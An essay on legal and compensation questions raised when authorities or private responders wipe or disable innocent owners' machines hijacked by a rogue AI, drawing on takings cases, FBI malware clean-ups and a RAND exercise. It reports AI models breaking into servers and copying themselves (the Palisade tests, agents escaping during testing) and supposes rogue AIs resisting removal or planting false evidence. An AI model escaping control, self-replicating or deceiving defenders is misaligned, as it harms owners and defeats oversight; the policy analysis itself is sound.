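A jury awarded Baker $44,555.76 for the house and $15,100.83 for her belongings. The city had offered the full amount before trial, but she turned it down because the city wouldn't promise to treat later owners better. The city then appealed to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas. Writing for the court in *Baker v. City of McKinney*, Higginson (2023) rejected the broad rule from *Lech*. But he held that, under a long-standing exception for necessity, the US Constitution doesn't require payment for destruction that is objectively necessary in an active emergency to prevent imminent harm to people. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024.

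Baker then turned to the Texas constitution, which protects property from being "taken, damaged, or destroyed" for public use without compensation. The trial court, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas, allowed this in June 2025 in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs Reelection of Remedy* (2025). The Fifth Circuit upheld the full $59,656.59 on 22 May in *Baker v. City of McKinney* (2026). The judges followed a 1980 Texas case in which police destroyed a house to recapture three escaped convicts.

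This is encouraging for owners of hijacked machines, but the Texas constitution binds only Texan officials. If the FBI wiped a server in Texas, the family would have to rely on the US Constitution, under which Baker lost. They might do better if the attack threatened only property, because Higginson left open whether the exception covers more than danger to people. They would also have to persuade a court that files count as property. Under the 1980 case, a "great public calamity", such as war or pestilence, may also excuse the government from paying. A rogue AI spreading through thousands of machines could well qualify, and the owners of all those machines could then go unpaid.

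### One owner and a public benefit

In *Armstrong v. United States* (1960), the Supreme Court said that compensation is meant to stop the government from making a few people bear burdens that the whole public should bear. Higginson ruled against Baker but admitted that this plainly applied to her, and that scholars have tended to think the necessity exception wrongs people in her position. Her lawyers at the Institute for Justice (2026) argue that when the government damages property for a public good, it must bear the cost, "not the unlucky property owner".

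Officials have much less to fear from a duty to compensate owners if the treasury pays. The traditional objection to compensation is that officials who have to pay will hesitate. In 1788 Pennsylvania's highest court told the story of the Lord Mayor of London, who in 1666 wouldn't order the demolition of forty wooden houses for fear that their owners would sue him, and half the city burned. But the mayor was worried about his own money. A department that pays from its budget may still hesitate, but some hesitation is useful, because an official who has to find $900 for every disk the department erases has a reason to ask whether deleting the malware would be enough.

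Another objection is that owners, like everybody who uses the internet, already benefit when responders can shut down other people's hijacked machines, so perhaps they should accept the occasional loss in return. This is reasonable when the loss is an evening offline. It is less convincing when a small business loses $90,000 of records, since the business would have to be saved from a great many attacks to come out ahead.

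A defender of *Miller* would object instead that the public is stopping the owner's property from hurting people, not taking anything useful from her, and that nobody has to be paid to stop doing harm. I think this argument justifies wiping the machine better than it justifies refusing to pay her.

Neither the family nor the hospital chose the danger, and the AI could just as easily have ended up on someone else's server. The jurist John Salmond, whom Dumont quotes, thought that a loss should stay where it falls unless moving it serves some good purpose, because moving it doesn't make it smaller. Compensating the owners of hijacked servers serves such a purpose by spreading the loss. Wiping the 10,000 machines in the earlier example cost their owners $9 million, which could ruin some of them. Divided among American households, the same loss would be about seven cents each. Owners who expect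 payment are also more likely to report an infection.

The argument from public benefit doesn't apply if a wipe protects only one company from one attack, because taxpayers then have no more reason than the family to pay for the wipe.

### Choosing who pays

| Payer | Reason to choose them | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The responder | They decided to do the damage | They may have gained nothing, and may not act next time |
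| Those protected | They would otherwise have suffered the harm | Nobody may know who they are |
| The AI's developer | It created the danger | It may be unknown, insolvent or not at fault |
| A careless owner | They made the break-in easier | The loss may be far greater than the fault |
| The state | It can spread the cost | Taxpayers pay for other people's mistakes |

A company that wipes a stranger's server to save its own should pay, like the owner of the Reynolds. A volunteer who does it to save a hospital is more like Christie's pilot. Christie mentions one scholar's reading of the Talmud, under which people who destroy property to save their own lives must pay for it, but rescuers are excused even though the strict law would make them pay. The rule for hijacked machines should be similar. A rescuer should pay for damage that a careful person would have avoided, such as data lost by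 wiping a disk when a tested deletion command was available, and somebody else should pay for the rest.

Maritime law has a method for charging the people who benefit. When a crew throws cargo overboard to save a ship, the owners of the ship and all the cargo share the loss in proportion to the value of their property. Suppose wiping a family's hijacked computer costs the family $4,800 and saves two companies from losing $60,000 and $36,000. Each company would pay five cents for every dollar it was saved, or $3,000 and $1,800. At sea, the owner of the discarded cargo also bears a share, because that cargo would have sunk with the ship. The family's files may never have been in danger from the attack on the companies, so the family should be paid in full. But a responder often stops an AI before anybody knows whom it would have attacked next, so there may be no identifiable beneficiaries to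 charge.

The developer is a better candidate to pay compensation when its own system has escaped. In *Mouse's Case*, the owner of goods thrown overboard had a claim against a ferryman who had overloaded the boat, not against the passenger who threw them out. By the same reasoning, a developer that carelessly let its AI escape should pay for the harm caused by wiping the owner's machine as well as by the AI's break-in.

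Some American legislators want to make it easier for third parties to claim compensation from AI developers. In November 2026 two Democrats and a Republican in the House of Representatives published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would set federal safety requirements for the most advanced AI, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the discussion draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months. Representative Lori Trahan has separately proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

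An AI that breaks into a family's server without anyone's instruction clearly takes an unintended action against a third party. The wipe is harder to classify because the responder did it. The family would have to argue that a developer should expect people to wipe machines that its AI has hijacked, which seems right. But if a criminal told the model to spread, the developer could say that somebody did intend the action. There may also be two developers. In the Palisade tests, Claude models broke into servers and installed a Qwen model there, so one company's model did the break-in and another company's model would have carried out whatever came next. It seems fairer to charge the company behind the first model, since the second was only the software that the first installed.

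Europe also has a gap in its liability rules. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such rules after the EU withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive. Part of that debate is about harm that AI systems cause during testing, before they reach the market. OpenAI's agents got out during testing in July.

An owner's carelessness can reduce what the others owe. The *Restatement* rule on entering land, which Sussmann quotes, denies payment altogether if the owner's negligence caused the danger. That would be harsh on a pensioner who never changed the password printed on a router. A reduction that grows with the fault is fairer. An IT department that ignored three warnings might lose half its claim, while the pensioner would lose nothing.

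The state's main advantage is speed. Baker waited almost six years for a final ruling, even though she knew who had damaged her house. A family with a wiped server may not know who made the AI, where it came from or which companies it would have attacked. A public fund could pay the family within weeks, then try to recover the money from the developer or from a company that the wipe protected. Taxpayers would bear the loss when the fund can't find anyone to recover from, and the *Armstrong* principle gives them good reason to pay in those cases.

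### The loss on one server

Suppose a family has a server with hardware worth $3,000 and files worth $5,000. A rogue AI breaks in, and a technician would charge $400 to remove it without harming the files, so the infected server is worth $7,600 to the family. A responder wipes it. Reinstalling the software costs $200, so the server is now worth $2,800 to the family, and the wipe has cost them $4,800.

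This assumes that the files would otherwise have survived. If there was an even chance that the AI would destroy them before anybody removed the AI, then just before the wipe the files were worth only $2,500 and the infected server $5,100, so the family's loss from the wipe falls to $2,300. But the loss measured from before the break-in is $5,200.

| Starting point | Value at that point | Value after the wipe | Loss |
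|---|---|---|---|
| Before the break-in | $8,000 | $2,800 | $5,200 |
| Just before the wipe, with the files safe | $7,600 | $2,800 | $4,800 |
| Just before the wipe, with an even chance of losing the files | $5,100 | $2,800 | $2,300 |

More generally, if p is the chance that the AI would have destroyed the files, the wipe costs the family $5,000 × (1 − p) − $200. The $200 is what they save by reinstalling instead of paying the technician. The wipe leaves them better off if p is above 96%. It also leaves them $100 ahead if they have a complete backup that costs $100 to restore.

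The fair starting point depends on who is paying. A responder didn't cause the break-in and shouldn't have to pay for it, so a careful responder could owe at most $2,300 if the files really had an even chance of being destroyed anyway. A developer responsible for the AI caused everything that followed and should pay the full $5,200. It can't reasonably ask to pay less just because its own AI would probably have destroyed the files anyway. If both are liable, they can divide the bill. The developer then pays at least $2,900, which covers $400 for the cleaning that the break-in made necessary and $2,500 for putting the files in danger.

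The discount hurts the family if only the responder can pay. Across 1,000 such servers, about 500 families would have lost their files anyway and are $200 better off for the wipe, while the other 500 are $4,800 worse off. The average loss is $2,300, but no family loses that amount, and nobody can tell which families are in which group. This is another reason for a public fund to compensate every family based on the earlier starting point and let the other parties divide the cost.

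The responder should also have to prove the risk to the files, p, because each increase of ten percentage points reduces what the payer owes by $500. Finding the AI already encrypting the disk would be good evidence of a high risk, but merely finding it on the machine would not.

### Paying farmers for culled animals

Governments have long paid innocent owners for property they destroy to stop something from spreading. During Britain's foot-and-mouth epidemic of 2001, the authorities killed about four million animals to control the disease and paid farmers a little over £1.1 billion in compensation. In the United States, the Department of Agriculture has paid poultry farmers well over $1 billion since 2022 for flocks it destroyed because of bird flu.

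Christie notes that American law provides partial compensation for cattle destroyed because of foot-and-mouth disease, and he gives two reasons. The public benefits, so it should bear much of the loss. The authorities also need farmers' cooperation, which they are more likely to get if they pay. A farmer is often the first to notice a sick animal, and some farmers won't call the vet if it means losing the herd without compensation.

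Suppose a family notices something odd about its server, can't get a technician in time, and knows that a report will lead to a wipe. If they keep quiet, the server is worth $5,100 to them on average, given the even chance of losing the files. If they report it, they are left with $2,800 plus any compensation, so they gain from reporting only if the payment is more than $2,300. If the payment is more than $5,200, they profit from the hijacking, because they end up with more than the $8,000 they had before the break-in. A payment between $2,300 and $5,200 gives them a reason to report the AI and still some reason to keep it out.

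The rules for livestock deal with the same problem in detail. For foot-and-mouth disease, Britain values an infected animal as it was just before infection, so the illness doesn't reduce the farmer's compensation. The equivalent for a hijacked server would be its value just before the break-in. For bird flu, Britain pays only for healthy birds that it culls, and the United States pays nothing for birds that die of the disease before the cull, so a farmer who waits a week to report an outbreak can claim for fewer birds. Since December 2024, large American poultry farms that have already had an outbreak must also pass an audit of their precautions before they can claim for another one.

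A scheme for servers could borrow most of this. It could pay in full for a machine whose owner reports the AI promptly, less if the owner knew and delayed, and nothing for a second infection through the same unrepaired security hole. It can't easily borrow the valuation method. A valuer can look at a cow before slaughter and check what similar cows have sold for, but nobody can inspect files after a wipe, so an owner could falsely claim that the disk held a finished novel worth $50,000. Standard payments for ordinary machines, with larger sums for owners who can show records of what they lost, would limit false claims without making every family prove the value of its tax papers.

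### Files that money can't replace

The $5,000 for the family's files is hard to assess if they are photographs of a dead grandmother, because nobody can recreate them and their market price is close to zero. A payment of that size could cover the loss of a business's customer records if the business would spend $5,000 to recreate them.

Courts have found ways to avoid awarding nothing. McKinney argued that Baker should have proved the market value of her belongings, but the Fifth Circuit accepted her estimates of the cost of repair and replacement. That cost doesn't cover sentimental value, though, and her belongings included antique dolls that her mother had left her. Texas courts have gone further for heirlooms. In *Brown v. Frontier Theatres* (1963), the state's Supreme Court let a family recover the special value to them of things such as a wedding veil that had burned in a fire. A jury's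 figure in such cases will be partly arbitrary, but a modest sum is better than treating irreplaceable things such as photographs as worthless.

Money is a poor remedy for the loss of irreplaceable files, but a responder can often prevent that loss by copying the disk before wiping it. The copy will include the AI's files, so the responder has to keep it disconnected and have somebody remove them before returning the rest. The responder should also encrypt the copy and not read the owner's files. There may not be time to make a copy while the server is attacking a hospital, although the responder could cut its connection first. A compensation scheme could encourage copying by charging responders for irreplaceable files that they had time to save but didn't.

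## Who may disable the machine, and what past operations did

In the 2011 Coreflood case, the FBI deleted malware only from computers whose owners had agreed in writing. Since 2021 it has repeatedly deleted malware from private machines with a judge's permission but without asking the owners. These operations are the best evidence of what happens when a public authority responds, though none targeted an AI.

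### PlugX

PlugX is a program that lets hackers run commands on other people's Windows computers and steal their files. One version belonged to Mustang Panda, a hacking group that the FBI believes is paid by the Chinese government. This version spread on USB drives, and every copy contacted the same internet address for instructions. Whoever controlled the server at that address could command all the copies.

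The French security company Sekoia took over the server. According to The Record's *DOJ deletes China-linked PlugX malware off more than 4,200 US computers*, Sekoia counted between 90,000 and 100,000 infected internet addresses and worked out how to clean the machines remotely. It was worried about doing so without legal authority. In April 2024 it published its findings and offered the method to national authorities, so that each country could decide whether to clean the machines on its territory. France began its clean-up on 18 July.

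The FBI got its first warrant on 28 August. One of its agents described the method in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Ninth Search and Seizure*:

1. An infected computer contacted the server.
2. The server asked for the computer's internet address, which showed whether it was in the United States.
3. If it was, the server sent a self-delete command that the hackers had built into PlugX.
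4. PlugX deleted its files and the settings that started it automatically, then stopped and erased itself.

The FBI had tested the command and found that it didn't affect the owner's files and programs. The warrant didn't allow the FBI to copy the owner's content or change anything else on the computer.

Each warrant lasted 14 days, so the FBI kept applying for new ones. The ninth and last expired on 3 January 2025. By then the FBI had deleted PlugX from about 4,258 American computers and networks, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*. At least 45,000 American addresses had contacted the server since September 2023, but one computer can use many addresses over a year, so these figures don't show what share of the infected machines the FBI cleaned.

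The owners found out afterwards. The FBI asked the court to let it delay notice until 11 January, so the first owners may have waited more than four months. It then sent the notices to internet providers and asked them to inform their customers.

Sekoia had also found a more intrusive method that cleaned the USB drive as well as the computer. The steps the FBI listed affect only the computer, so an infected drive could bring PlugX back.

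### Mail servers and routers

Early in 2021, hackers broke into thousands of mail servers running Microsoft Exchange and left web shells, small scripts that let them return. Many owners removed the scripts, but hundreds remained at the end of March. SecureWorld reported that the FBI told a judge most of the remaining owners were unlikely to remove theirs because the scripts were hard to find. The FBI then copied the scripts and deleted them from the servers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Court-Authorized Effort to Disrupt Exploitation of Microsoft Exchange Server*, the FBI didn't fix the weakness that let the hackers in or look for anything else they had left. The owners were responsible for both once they heard from the FBI.

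In December 2023 the FBI cleaned hundreds of home and small-office routers that Chinese state hackers were using as relays to hide where their attacks came from. Most were too old to get security updates. The FBI deleted the malware, known as KV, and cut the routers' connection to the hackers. But restarting a router would undo this protection and leave the router open to reinfection, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People’s Republic of China used to conceal hacking*.

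A month later the FBI did much the same to routers that Russian military intelligence had taken over using malware called Moobot. It also blocked anyone from managing these routers over the internet. This kept the Russians out, but would also have shut out someone managing a parent's router from another city. Owners could reverse the change with a factory reset, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Conducts Court-Authorized Disruption of Botnet*.

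Later in 2024 the FBI sent disabling commands to the malware on Raptor Train, a botnet of more than 200,000 routers, cameras and other devices. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet Used by People's Republic of China* describes an attempt to stop the clean-up by flooding the FBI's equipment with traffic. The attempt failed, but a responder should expect a rogue AI to resist a clean-up too.

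In April 2026 the FBI repaired the settings of routers that Russian military intelligence was using to steal passwords, and closed off the access the hackers had used, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Conducts Court-Authorized Disruption of DNS Hijacking Network*. In November the FBI and foreign partners removed Gootloader, a program that had given ransomware gangs access to victims' computers, from more than 100 servers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026) links Gootloader to ransomware attacks that cost 44 American victims about $28.8 million.

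| Operation | Measure | Machines | How owners learned of it | Effect on owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange, 2021 | Copying and deleting web shells | Hundreds of US computers | Email from the FBI, or a message through their provider | No damage reported, but the weakness remained |
| KV, December 2023 | Deleting malware and blocking its controllers | Hundreds of US routers | From the FBI or their provider | Normal use unaffected, and a restart undid the protection |
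| Moobot, January 2024 | Copying and deleting files, blocking remote management | Hundreds of routers | Through their provider | Normal use unaffected, and a factory reset undid the block |
| Raptor Train, 2024 | Disabling commands to the malware | A botnet of more than 200,000 devices worldwide | Through their provider, for US owners | Normal use unaffected |
| PlugX, August 2024 to January 2025 | Self-delete command | About 4,258 US computers and networks | Through their provider and public notices, possibly more than four months later for the first owners | Normal use unaffected |
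| Russian router network, April 2026 | Resetting settings and closing the way in | Routers in more than 23 states | Through their provider | Normal use unaffected, and owners could reverse the changes |
| Gootloader, November 2026 | Removing malware | More than 100 servers | Notices, with help from internet providers and the nonprofit Shadowserver Foundation | No damage reported |

Nearly everything in the last column comes from the Justice Department, which has an interest in reporting that nothing went wrong. Owners who never knew their router was infected are also unlikely to connect a fault with an FBI command they hear about months later. The department's claim is still believable, because the FBI tested most of these commands beforehand and aimed them at specific files or settings.

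But the FBI didn't wipe an owner's disk or force a whole machine to shut down in any of these cases, so they are good evidence for careful deletion and offer little evidence about harsher measures. The malware was also easier to remove than a rogue AI would be, because PlugX came with a command to delete itself and each web shell was in a known place.

### Devices left infected

Police can also seize the servers that control a botnet and leave the hijacked machines alone. In March 2026 American investigators seized domains, virtual servers and other equipment used to run four botnets, Aisuru, KimWolf, JackSkid and Mossad. Together the botnets had infected more than three million devices, hundreds of thousands of them in the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks*. The investigators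 didn't intrude on anyone's camera or router, but the devices stayed infected.

An earlier takedown, in August 2025, freed as many as 95,000 devices for other criminals to capture, according to McMillan (2025) in the Wall Street Journal article *The FBI Destroyed an Internet Weapon, but Criminals Picked Up the Pieces*. Such devices can often belong to only one botnet at a time, so the old botnet had kept rivals out. Damian Menscher, an engineer at Google, told McMillan that the Aisuru botnet took more than a quarter of the freed devices and immediately began launching record-breaking attacks.

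The botnet that lost these devices was Rapper Bot. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Oregon man charged with administering “Rapper Bot” DDoS-for-hire Botnet* gives its size as roughly 65,000 to 95,000 devices, so the Journal's figure is the top of that range. Aisuru's share would be at least 16,000 devices, or 24,000 if the higher figure is right. The Defense Criminal Investigative Service, a Pentagon agency, took control of Rapper Bot, although the Journal credits the FBI with the takedown. Aisuru also had devices of its own, so the takedown explains only part of its strength.

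Seven months later, investigators seized the servers of four botnets, including Aisuru. By then, several newer botnets were competing for the same vulnerable devices (Krebs on Security, 2026).

A responder who removes an intruder without closing the way in may only leave the machine open to the next one. Closing it means changing a password or installing an update, which intrudes on the owner more than deletion alone. This is usually worthwhile against an AI that can break in again within the hour, provided the responder tells the owner any new password.

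A seizure also works only if the hijacked machines depend on something the police can seize. Sality, a botnet that had been installing malware for 23 years, passed commands directly from one infected computer to another. In September 2026, American and European authorities seized domains linked to it, according to *Russian Malicious Software Operation Dismantled, Feds in LA Say* (2026). An AI that carries its own weights needs no commands, so its copies would keep running after such a seizure.

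### Warrants and delayed notice

The FBI's authority for these clean-ups comes from Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, which governs search warrants. Judges could once authorise searches only in their own districts, with few exceptions, which was of little use against malware spread across the country. In April 2016, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Digital Searches and Seizures*, the Supreme Court sent Congress two changes to the rule, one for computers whose location is unknown and one for investigations involving computers in many districts. Congress didn't block them, and they took effect that December.

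The second change is now Rule 41(b)(6)(B). It lets one judge authorise officers to search computers remotely, and to seize or copy information on them, if three things are true:

- The officers are investigating a breach of section 1030(a)(5), the federal law against damaging computers.
- Somebody has damaged the computers without authorisation.
- The computers are in at least five of the 94 federal districts.

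The rule doesn't mention deletion. The FBI argues that malware is evidence of a crime and a tool for committing it, and that deleting it is a way of seizing it. This stretches the word "seize" slightly, since the FBI doesn't have to keep a copy, but police who take a burglar's crowbar out of a house have still removed it even if they then destroy it.

The same reasoning would cover deleting a rogue AI's files. It applies less well to shutting down the whole server, because the rule is about information and the PlugX warrant excluded the seizure of any physical property. Wiping the disk would be even harder to justify, because most of the files on it would belong to the owner and have no part in the crime.

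Another difficulty arises if the AI acted on its own. Section 1030(a)(5)(A) punishes whoever "knowingly causes" the transmission of harmful code and intends the damage, and an AI is not a person who can commit a crime. The FBI could still open an investigation before anyone knew whether a person was behind the attack. But it would be better for Congress to write a rule for this case than for judges to approve warrants on the assumption that a criminal may be involved.

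Officers must ordinarily make reasonable efforts to give the owner a copy of the warrant and a receipt. A judge may delay this if telling the owner at once could have a harmful result, such as the destruction of evidence, but for no more than 30 days unless the facts justify longer. In the PlugX case, the FBI argued that the clean-up would take weeks and that, if it became known, the hackers could change the malware and do more damage to the machines not yet reached.

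That is a good reason for secrecy, and it would apply even more strongly to a rogue AI that can read owners' email. But it applies only while the operation is under way. One drawback of secrecy is that an owner who doesn't know about the clean-up can't warn the FBI that the machine is running something delicate.

Getting a warrant need not take long. In the PlugX operation, the agent swore his statement to the judge by telephone. If each copy of a rogue AI has a one-in-ten chance of producing another copy in any hour, the number of hijacked machines grows on average by about a fifth in two hours but almost tenfold in a day. At that rate, waiting for a court to open in the morning could do the public much more harm than the short delay of phoning a judge at night.

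EFF objected to the rule change in 2016 because innocent people could have their computers "hacked a second time, by their government". It also warned that judges would approve searches of machines abroad. In a joint campaign with the Tor Project and dozens of other organisations, EFF complained that a process meant for procedural questions had expanded the government's power to hack.

Just Security's *We're From the Government, We're Here to Help*, written about the Exchange operation, makes the opposing case. Some businesses that run mail servers lack the skill to find a hidden script, and hackers can use a server they still control to attack other people as well as its owner.

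The FBI's record since then does not show the damage that EFF feared. But EFF was right that the second intrusion is still an intrusion, and its complaint about who made the rule remains strong. A judge considering a warrant hears only the government's side, not the owners'. The Conversation's *The FBI is breaking into corporate computers to remove malicious code* describes courts as becoming "de facto cybersecurity regulators". A legislature could have decided how quickly the FBI must tell owners and who pays if a clean-up goes wrong, but a rule about where judges can send officers settles neither question.

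### Private responders

The best-known vigilante clean-up began in 2017 with BrickerBot, a program that logged in to cameras, routers and similar devices with their factory passwords, then corrupted their storage and cut their internet connection. Many of the devices never worked again. The security firm Radware, which described BrickerBot that April, recorded 1,895 such attempts on one of its decoys in four days.

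BrickerBot's author, who called himself Janit0r, said he was keeping insecure devices out of the hands of criminals. The danger was real, since a botnet of such devices called Mirai had helped knock Twitter, Netflix and other large websites offline in October 2016. When Janit0r retired in December 2017, he claimed to have disabled more than ten million devices, though nobody could verify the number.

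Even if its author had good motives, BrickerBot would fail most of the tests of necessity. It attacked devices because they were vulnerable, whether or not they were attacking anybody, so many of its targets were at risk of being hijacked but hadn't been hijacked yet. A gentler measure was also available, since restarting a device removes Mirai and changing its password helps to keep Mirai out. And the author didn't tell owners what had happened. Somebody whose camera dies for no apparent reason may well buy the same model again and leave the password unchanged.

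In the United States, private clean-ups are usually crimes. Section 1030 defines damage as "any impairment to the integrity or availability" of data, programs or systems. A forced shutdown makes a system unavailable and a wipe destroys data, so a responder who does either on purpose without authorisation commits an offence. Careful deletion is risky too, because it means entering the machine and changing what is on it. The owner's consent can make these acts lawful, but good motives don't. The law exempts authorised police work but not private responders.

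The necessity defence described earlier comes mostly from cases about who pays for damage, and it may not protect a responder from prosecution. In 2001 the Supreme Court called it an open question whether federal courts can recognise a necessity defence that Congress hasn't written into a statute. So a volunteer who shuts down a server to save a hospital's patients would be relying on a prosecutor's decision not to bring charges.

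Representative Tom Graves introduced the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act in 2017 and again in 2019, but Congress never passed it. The bill would have given victims of hacking a defence against prosecution if they notified the FBI and then left their own network to identify an attacker, disrupt the attack or destroy their stolen files. It called innocent owners' machines "intermediary computers" and would have protected little more than looking around on them to trace the attack. A company still could not have shut down a family's hijacked server, and the owners of these machines would have remained free to sue.

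The main arguments for letting private companies do more are their skill and speed. They often find the intruder first. Lumen's research group identified Raptor Train in July 2023, more than a year before the FBI announced that it had disrupted the botnet. Sekoia could have started cleaning PlugX machines in April 2024, about four months before the first American warrant. Such delays are tolerable with an old spying program but could be disastrous with an AI that copies itself in under an hour.

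The case against letting private responders disable machines is that they act without a judge, have no duty to tell owners and often have a strong interest in the outcome. Himma's worry about prediction also becomes more serious with more responders. If three security companies clean the same server on the same night, the second may mistake the first for the intruder, and someone may delete the evidence of who the original intruder was before the third arrives. A foreign government that finds an American company inside its hospitals' servers may not believe that the company acted alone.

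A government could get much of the speed without giving up the public order if it approved companies in advance, agreed with them on which measures they may use, and kept a judge on call. Companies already do much of the technical work in official operations. Akamai says it gathered intelligence and helped disrupt the controlling servers in the months before the March 2026 seizures, and the Justice Department thanked nearly two dozen organisations. Court approval isn't enough by itself, though, since Microsoft had it when it cut off No-IP's innocent customers.

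### Japan's law

Japan has gone further than the United States in creating a legal power for this kind of emergency. In May 2025 its parliament passed two laws on what the government calls active cyber defence. They let specially appointed police officers enter a server being used in an attack and neutralise it, for example by deleting the attacking program, if the need is urgent and leaving the server alone could cause serious harm. The officers can also order the server's operator to neutralise it. The prime minister can call in the Self-Defense Forces against especially sophisticated foreign attacks on important systems.

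An independent commission must approve these measures beforehand, or review them afterwards if there was no time to ask. If the server is abroad, the police must first consult the foreign minister. The government set 1 October 2026 as the starting date for the neutralisation powers, and the parts of the laws on analysing communications data are due to follow in 2027. So there is hardly any record yet by which to judge them.

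The Japanese approach is meant to prevent harm, so it suits a rogue AI better than Rule 41 does. An officer doesn't have to describe deletion as seizing evidence or assume that a human criminal is involved. Its weakness is that when an AI is spreading, the commission will often be able to review a wipe only afterwards, when it can criticise a mistake but can't undo it.

### Machines abroad

The FBI checked the address of every PlugX computer because an American judge has no authority over computers abroad. Such checks aren't perfect. Techdirt's *FBI Flexes Rule 41 Powers, Uses Remote Access Technique* points out that the FBI described its targets in the Exchange case only as "presumptively U.S.-based", so some of those servers may have been in other countries.

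The simplest solution is to ask the other country's government. After Sekoia presented its method through Europol, the European police agency, authorities cleaned machines in Malta, Portugal, Croatia, Slovakia and Austria as well as France. But a government may refuse, or take a week to answer while attackers use a server on its territory to attack hospitals elsewhere.

Governments disagree about whether entering a foreign server always breaks international law. Britain has said that no specific rule forbids it in every case, while France considers many such intrusions a breach of sovereignty. If the intrusion is unlawful, a state usually can't justify it as a countermeasure, because countermeasures are only allowed against a state that has itself broken the law. A country where an AI happened to find a poorly protected server probably hasn't done so.

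That leaves the plea of necessity. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out its conditions in article 25 of its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The articles aren't a treaty, but courts often rely on them. A state can plead necessity only if:

- its act is the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent danger;
- the act doesn't seriously harm an essential interest of the other state or of the international community;
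- the duty it is breaking doesn't rule out the plea;
- it did not itself contribute to the emergency.

One of the Commission's examples involves dangerous private property. In March 1967 the *Torrey Canyon*, an oil tanker registered in Liberia, ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters. When attempts to save the ship failed, Britain bombed it to burn off the remaining oil, and no state protested.

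Disabling a hijacked server that is shutting down another country's power grid could meet the first condition if the host government has refused to act or can't be reached, but not if a call to the local police would be enough. The second condition could rule out disabling the servers of a foreign hospital or bank. The last condition is a problem for any country whose own company let the AI escape. A private company's carelessness doesn't usually count as the state's own act, but a government that knew about the risk and did nothing would have a weaker plea.

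Under Article 27, a successful plea leaves open "the question of compensation for any material loss". A state that was right to wipe a server in Warsaw may therefore still have to pay for it, as the shipowner in Duluth had to pay for the dock. The article doesn't specify the amount or who should receive it. Poland would normally have to make the claim on the owner's behalf, so compensation for a family's lost photographs might depend on whether its government thought they were worth a diplomatic dispute.

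### What officials found hard

In 2025 RAND simulated a rogue AI emergency with people who might have to handle a real one. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the exercise, called Robot Insurgency, which RAND held four times with 50 participants in total, including 17 current or former government officials. Each group spent two hours playing the president's senior security advisers. They first learned that, in the scenario, a huge cyberattack had hijacked vehicles, robots and other machines and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the scenario, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control were behind the attack and were spreading around the world.

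The participants struggled most with not knowing who was responsible. If China had launched the attack, they wanted to prepare for a wider conflict, but if it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help in locking down networks, and they couldn't do both. That uncertainty matters less when deciding whether to disable an innocent owner's machine, because a server that is attacking a hospital needs disabling whoever is behind it. The participants listed isolating suspect data centres among the steps worth taking in either case.

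All four groups wanted to shut down particular machines without shutting down everything, and thought the government was poorly equipped to do so. The government didn't know which machines were where and would need information from the owners and the companies that ran them. In two of the exercises, participants disagreed about whether to encourage civilians to destroy dangerous machines. Some thought an emergency on this scale called for it, while others feared people would destroy equipment needed for the recovery.

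The exercises are useful evidence of what governments haven't prepared, but they can't show which measures would work, because participants were reacting to an invented story and nobody had to disable anything. Participants asked for a list of what to unplug, a way to reach companies quickly if the AI had compromised the telephone network, and rules for dealing with an attacker that isn't a person or a state. In every exercise, at least some participants also expected to need AI for defence, which raises the question of what that AI would be allowed to do to other people's machines.

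### An AI system as the responder

Suppose an AI system that protects a hospital's network traces an attack to a family's server, and could break in and delete the attacker within a minute. It could do this on its own judgement, at the owner's request or under a public order.

The moral case for letting software act on its own judgement is better than it may seem. Thomson thinks a third party may generally do for a victim whatever the victim may do, and her argument does not depend on the third party being human. If a passing technician may disable the server to save patients, it is hard to see why it would be wrong for software to do the same for the same reasons and with the same evidence.

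Such software can disable many clean machines even with a low error rate, because it acts millions of times. Suppose an AI defender examines ten million machines, of which 1,000 are hijacked, and mistakes only one clean machine in a thousand for a hijacked one. It will disable about 10,000 clean machines, ten for every hijacked one. To disable only ten clean machines, it could be wrong about only one in a million.

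The FBI had little trouble identifying computers infected with PlugX because they contacted the malware's control server. A copy of a rogue AI may give no such sign until it attacks, and it could plant false evidence to trick the defender into disabling a rival's machines or a hospital's backup server. Human responders make mistakes too, but they are less likely than an automated system to repeat one across thousands of machines within hours.

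When an AI disables a machine, no employee has typed the commands, so there is also nobody to hold to account in the usual way. Legally, the company that runs the AI would be the private responder, and would face the same prosecution as if an employee had typed them. That gives companies a reason to keep their systems out of strangers' machines, which is probably good for now. Without entering the family's server, an AI acting on its own judgement can still block it from reaching the hospital, warn the family's internet provider and prepare the evidence for a judge.

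An owner's request removes most of these difficulties. A family could install an AI defender on its own server with standing instructions, such as "delete any intruder, shut the server down if you can't, and never erase our files". The defender could then act without asking the family each time. It would have to check that any later change to the instructions came from the family, since an intruder on the server might be able to impersonate them. The family can authorize action only on its own property, so the defender would need separate permission to follow the intruder onto a neighbour's machine.

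This is also the best way to deal with owners who can't be reached in time, because they can decide in advance. But it requires owners to install the defender, and those whose routers still have a factory password are the least likely to do so.

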